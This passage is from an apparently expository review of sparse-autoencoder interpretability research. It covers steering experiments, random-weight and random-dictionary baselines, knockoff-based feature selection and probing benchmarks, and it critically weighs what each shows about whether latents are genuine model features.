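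We would expect a general sign to have a varied effect, but noise would look much the same. Telling them apart would require checking whether each latent's effect favours the right word in each context. Hoang and colleagues show that the pointer-like latents matter as a group, but they don't show that each latent has this pattern. Their results also come from one layer of one fairly small model.

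### Representations that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives some evidence of representations that serve several tasks. The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in its vocabulary, they calculated a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later in the text. They measured how a small change in an activation vector affects the model's final vectors, and averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

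J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later position) / ∂(activation vector)

Multiplying a token's output weights by J gives the direction for that token. Because of the averaging, the direction reflects what the model tends to do across contexts rather than what it does in one sentence.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The "Soccer" direction was strongly active just before the model answered. When they replaced it with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

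They then tested whether such directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They obtained a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and split it into a part that 16 token directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping one concept for another along this part brought the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so on 5%.

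The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so it is not very surprising that the directions control what the model says. The timing is more informative. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction to a user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought, the model reported lightning at the appropriate point in its answer. It didn't write the word earlier, so the direction did more than promote a word wherever possible.

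Another experiment shows that a model can use a concept without activating the direction for that concept's name. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to name the part of speech, the direction for "adjective" became active as the model read. When they asked only for the next word, the direction stayed inactive, but the model still supplied an adjective. Looking for a direction named after a concept would therefore miss some cases in which the model uses that concept.

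The best evidence for general use comes from the same researchers, who report that once "France" is active in this way, the model can go on to give its capital, currency or continent, so many later computations can apparently use one representation. But France, like the Golden Gate Bridge, is a single thing, so this is generality across tasks, not across the instances of a class. To show generality across a class, researchers would need to show that a representation of "country" is used in inferences about France, Japan and countries made up for the prompt.

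### What steering proves

Successful steering shows that a direction has some influence on the model's output. It doesn't prove that the direction represents a concept, though it is often taken as the strongest evidence for this. For example, the function vector from multiple-choice antonym prompts also had a strong effect, but on the query "salty" that effect was mostly to make the model produce a bracket.

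Promoting a few words can change a whole answer. Suppose the next word is either "street", with a logit of 2, or "bridge", with a logit of 0. The probability of "bridge" is 12%. If steering adds 3 to its logit, the probability rises to 73%. Once the model has written "bridge", the word becomes part of its input, and an ordinary continuation will include more about the bridge. Steering with the transit latent could have led the model in this way to describe walking across a bridge to the grocery store, even if the latent promoted little more than that word.

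One way to test this explanation is to ask for answers that don't contain the promoted words. If the transit latent represents transit, turning it up might change the model's estimate of how long a journey takes, even when the answer can only be a number. Another way is to use contexts where different words express the concept, as in the test with Spanish antonyms. The concept vectors passed that test, so they are a better example of a general representation than most steered latents.

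Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Concept vectors had little effect without examples in the prompt, and a copying latent has no single word to promote. Dana Arad and others, cited by Hoang and colleagues, distinguish latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. A latent of the first kind could detect every instance of a class and still be useless for steering.

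Steering also usually makes a direction much stronger than normal. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues multiplied their vectors by ten. At that strength, concept vectors moved the model towards the right relation, but patching the same heads at their normal strength had little effect on its answers. The model can respond to a general representation of "antonym", but it seems to rely mostly on more particular ones to solve these tasks.

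## Do feature dictionaries beat random baselines and simpler methods?

A convincing label and an effect on the model's output are evidence that an SAE latent is one of the model's features, but this evidence is weaker if latents that owe little to training do equally well. Researchers have tested this by replacing either the model or part of the dictionary with random numbers. Others have asked whether SAEs are more useful than older methods such as probes.

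### Latents in an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, though one of these kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so "ferry" had a different vector each time it appeared.

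They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in the control. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

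The text an untrained network receives still has structure. Each token always enters as the same vector, and random layers mostly keep different vectors apart. Suppose "ferry" enters as (1, 0), "bridge" enters as (0, 1), and a random layer maps (a, b) to (2a + b, a + 3b). "Ferry" becomes (2, 1) and "bridge" becomes (1, 3), so an SAE can still give each word its own latent. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that a random network may make its inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

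The labels for these latents were often much broader than the latents. In an untrained Pythia 6.9B, one latent's top passages all contained the word "trainers", which variously meant people at a tennis club, medical training devices and shoes. Its label began with "nouns denoting people who train others". In another random version of the model, a latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label described people or entities with authority. In both cases, the label named a general class even though the passages shared only a piece of text.

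To measure how far a latent depends on one token, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token. A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had a noticeable group of latents that fired on many tokens and still had good labels. Entropy isn't a direct measure of generality, since a latent for various punctuation marks would also score fairly high.

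A good label score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something, because the text alone can produce one. But the random models mostly reproduced latents for single words. An untrained network seems unlikely to have a latent like the one Templeton and colleagues found for code errors, which fired on both misspelled variables and division by zero. The result casts the most doubt on latents with general names that researchers have tested only on the passages that activate them most strongly.

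### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. Five of the six researchers, including Galichin, had earlier reported finding latents for reasoning.

They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three restricted versions. In one, every latent has a fixed random direction, and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so training can change only the directions and the activation thresholds. In the least restricted version, directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

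The table shows results for Batch Top-K dictionaries with 73,728 latents in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

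The probe columns give the accuracy of classifiers for properties such as sentiment or programming language, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers some latents from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

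Labels also scored nearly as well when directions stayed near their random start, with an accuracy of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Some latents in the restricted dictionaries had quite abstract labels, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. But with a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of labels scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right, but their summary that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. No baseline matched the trained dictionary on everything. Fixed random directions came closest on single-latent probing, while directions kept near their random start came closest on editing. Across models, layers and types of SAE, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction,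 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would fail completely at changing the country and succeed completely at preserving the language. The 0.55 for fixed random directions is only slightly better than that. In the two other layers tested, even fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there are weak evidence about random dictionaries.

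The restricted dictionary that did best is also the least random. A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction r can still move to 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is a model feature at right angles to r. Its similarity to that feature is then 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore bring a latent much closer to a feature despite the restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to r to 0.95, which lowers the possible 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64. These declines are small, so their main point still holds.

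They also suggest that ordinary SAEs may learn mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. In one training run, reconstruction had nearly levelled off after 5% of the steps, while most directions were still close to where they started. But small adjustments alone can't explain fully trained dictionaries. If two latents from different random starts each keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting direction and share the same learned part, their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The latents that Paulo and Belrose matched between runs had a similarity of at least 0.7, so they must have moved much further towards something in the data.

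### When the true features are known

The true features of real models aren't known, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activation vectors from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each SAE's number of latents and average number of active latents to match the data.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of them, Batch Top-K, found three of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, plain Top-K, found 99.9%. It limits the number of active latents for each input separately, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter limit leaves training less room to find other solutions.

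In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the features, and the other types recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so a dictionary can describe typical vectors fairly well and still miss most of the features. The rare features may be the ones a researcher is looking for, such as one for an unusual kind of bug.

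The artificial features occurred independently, so this experiment leaves out the correlations that cause absorption. It shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right features, even when such features exist. Top-K's success doesn't show that it finds the right features in real models, since restricted Top-K dictionaries again did about as well as trained ones on Gemma.

### Chance matches among thousands of latents

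A large dictionary also makes it more likely that some latent will match a concept by luck. If none of 32,768 latents had anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries.

The method creates an artificial copy of each latent's activations. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from originals and copies together. For each latent j, the method compares the classifier's weights for the original and the copy:

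Wⱼ = |weight of original| − |weight of copy|

If a latent is useless, its copy should do better than the original about half the time. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all latents with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have had values of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

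Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but some could be good features unrelated to sentiment, such as a latent for full stops. The 10% limit holds on average over many repetitions, not necessarily for these 129 latents. It also depends on a realistic model of the activations, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution even though SAE activations are never negative and are often zero.

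Passing shows only that a latent helps predict the labels. A latent for the word "disappointing" could pass as easily as one for negative opinions in general. Knockoffs therefore help control chance matches, but they can't determine whether the model uses a latent or how general its content is.

### Probes and steering for known concepts

If SAEs find a model's features, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or happy tweets. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those latents. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, that used the activation vectors directly.

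SAE probes could look better than they are if researchers tried many of them and reported the best. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task by its results on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them, and compared the two sets of choices on separate test data. On Gemma-2-9B, with plenty of balanced training data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance.

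SAE probes gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, even though one would expect latents to be most useful when examples are scarce. If a latent already represents basketball players, a few names should be enough for a probe to find it. SAE probes also didn't help with unbalanced classes, and they did no better than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

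SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. Of the translations tested, it responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too general. When an ordinary probe does better after such a change, the more general information is in the model's activation vector but not in the latents selected for the SAE probe.

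Stronger baselines also reduced an apparent advantage of SAEs. On 19.6% of tasks, SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat baselines that read only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from the whole text.

Latents are functions of the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. With enough data, an ordinary probe on the vector should do at least as well as a probe on the latents, even if every latent is a true feature. The results with scarce data count more against SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might make probing only slightly easier.

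One latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences did have an advantage. Some of the sentences it picked out were labeled grammatical in a well-known dataset. Three language models checked 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the official labels. On those sentences, the latent was more accurate than a probe trained on the official labels, probably because a probe with many adjustable weights can also learn the labeling errors.

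The best-known comparison for steering is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. As *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a model has to answer an ordinary question while including a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then judges whether the answer is fluent, relevant and related to the concept. Turning up the SAE latent that best predicted the concept worked less well than fine-tuning the model or asking it to include the concept. Four simpler methods also did better than SAEs at detecting concepts in text.

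*AxBench* tests generality fairly well in one respect, because some of its prompts ask a language model to write about a concept while trying not to copy words from its definition. But if a latent performs worse than a prompt, that is only weak evidence against the latent. Developers train models to follow instructions, so asking a model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge works well whatever the dictionary contains.

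Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was also unfair to SAEs. They selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Some of the earlier failure may therefore have come from picking the wrong latent, which fits the distinction between latents that detect a concept and latents that make a model write about it. However, someone has to specify the concept before using the procedure, so it gives up part of what made SAEs attractive.

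In March 2025, before this reply, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. That was a judgement about where to spend effort, and it is compatible with some latents being genuine features.

### Computation without explicit features

In 2024, Lewis Smith, the DeepMind post's first author, had raised a more basic doubt in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He argued that a model's computation need not consist of explicit features that researchers could list and name. If he is right, even a perfect training method might not produce a complete dictionary, because no complete list exists.

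The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the difference with the example of someone who says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This can correctly describe how the program plays, even though nothing in the program represents such a rule. The tendency results from many calculations about other things.

Suppose a route planner adds up travel times and chooses the fastest route. In a town where the ferry takes 10 minutes and the bus takes 25, it always chooses the ferry. "It prefers ferries" predicts its behaviour there, but the planner represents only times, so it would choose the bus if the ferry slowed to 40 minutes. An SAE trained on the planner might still have a latent that fires whenever the ferry wins, and someone could reasonably but wrongly label it "preference for ferries".

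A defender of features can reply that the planner does have explicit parts, the travel times, and that these parts and the operations on them explain the preference, so it doesn't need a feature of its own. This is a good reply for the planner, but nobody knows whether all of a language model's behaviour can be explained this way. Experiments like the one with opposites in three languages suggest that some of it can.

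Smith's doubt fits Hume's account of generality better than Locke's. One could hope to find a counterpart of Locke's general idea in a dictionary, but Hume's account relies on a disposition, the readiness to recall other instances. A dictionary could contain a latent for every instance and still omit the disposition that makes one instance stand for the rest.

### Will better dictionaries help?

Some researchers attribute the poor results to current training methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better at probing under normal conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. The results on artificial data are more encouraging, since Top-K succeeded where other methods with the same information failed.

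In Peng and colleagues' 2026 work on a theory of atomic features, dictionaries shared a substantial part of their directions even when trained on different texts. Dictionaries whose directions stayed at independent random values would share almost none, so random baselines should fail a test of agreement between separately trained dictionaries. But a latent for the word "trainers" could also reappear in every dictionary, so agreement is better evidence of learned or recurring structure than of general concepts.

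### Discovering unknown concepts

The strongest defence of SAEs' practical value is that most of the unfavourable comparisons tested them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the theory of atomic features, distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Probing and steering require the researcher to supply the concept, but a researcher asking which concepts make people click on a headline is trying to find them. A probe can test whether surprise matters only if someone has already thought of surprise and labelled examples of it.

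An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one that the researcher doesn't know in advance will answer the question. An SAE provides a long list of candidates. The researcher can check which latents predict clicks, or the party of a politician giving a speech, and then read those latents' labels.

Peng, Movva and colleagues give examples of latents that fire on varied wording. One latent, trained on speeches in the US Congress and labelled as criticism of Congress for inaction, fires on a call to stop the rhetoric, a complaint about kicking the can down the road, and the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. Another fires on "Byzantine", "Eastern Roman Empire", "Constantinople", and French and Spanish names for the empire. The speech latent is better evidence of a general feature, because inaction in Congress has many instances while the Byzantine Empire is a single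 thing. However, a few selected passages can't show what else the latent fires on or which complaints it misses.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a case that gives some support to both sides. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE latent that fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. By examining it, they noticed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. They later found the same difference by looking at where an ordinary probe was most active. But they concede that an SAE can reveal many separate cues, while a single probe combines everything it uses into one direction.

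They also mention three earlier successes. SAEs had helped researchers remove bias from a classifier and find unwanted features in a model that predicts human preferences. In the third, ablating latents was better than the baselines at preventing a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. Each project studied a single case, and the baselines varied in quality.

Latents can help researchers make discoveries even if they aren't features of the model. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to propose that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can have people rate new headlines for surprise and compare the ratings with the clicks. If the more surprising headlines do get more clicks, the researcher has discovered something about headlines, even if the latent fired only on the word "shocking".

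The requirements are stricter when the discovery is about the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues' other main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who looked for what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. The labels they found included "rabbit" and "something that ends in *it*". To conclude that the model was planning a rhyme, researchers have to know that it uses these features, and the labels alone can't establish that.

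When SAEs are used to make discoveries about texts, the most relevant comparison would be with other ways of suggesting concepts, such as asking a language model how popular headlines differ from unpopular ones. A comparison with random directions would also be useful. Korznikov and colleagues tested their random dictionaries on four standard measures but not on hypothesis generation, so their results don't show how much of an SAE's value for discovery comes from the directions it learns.
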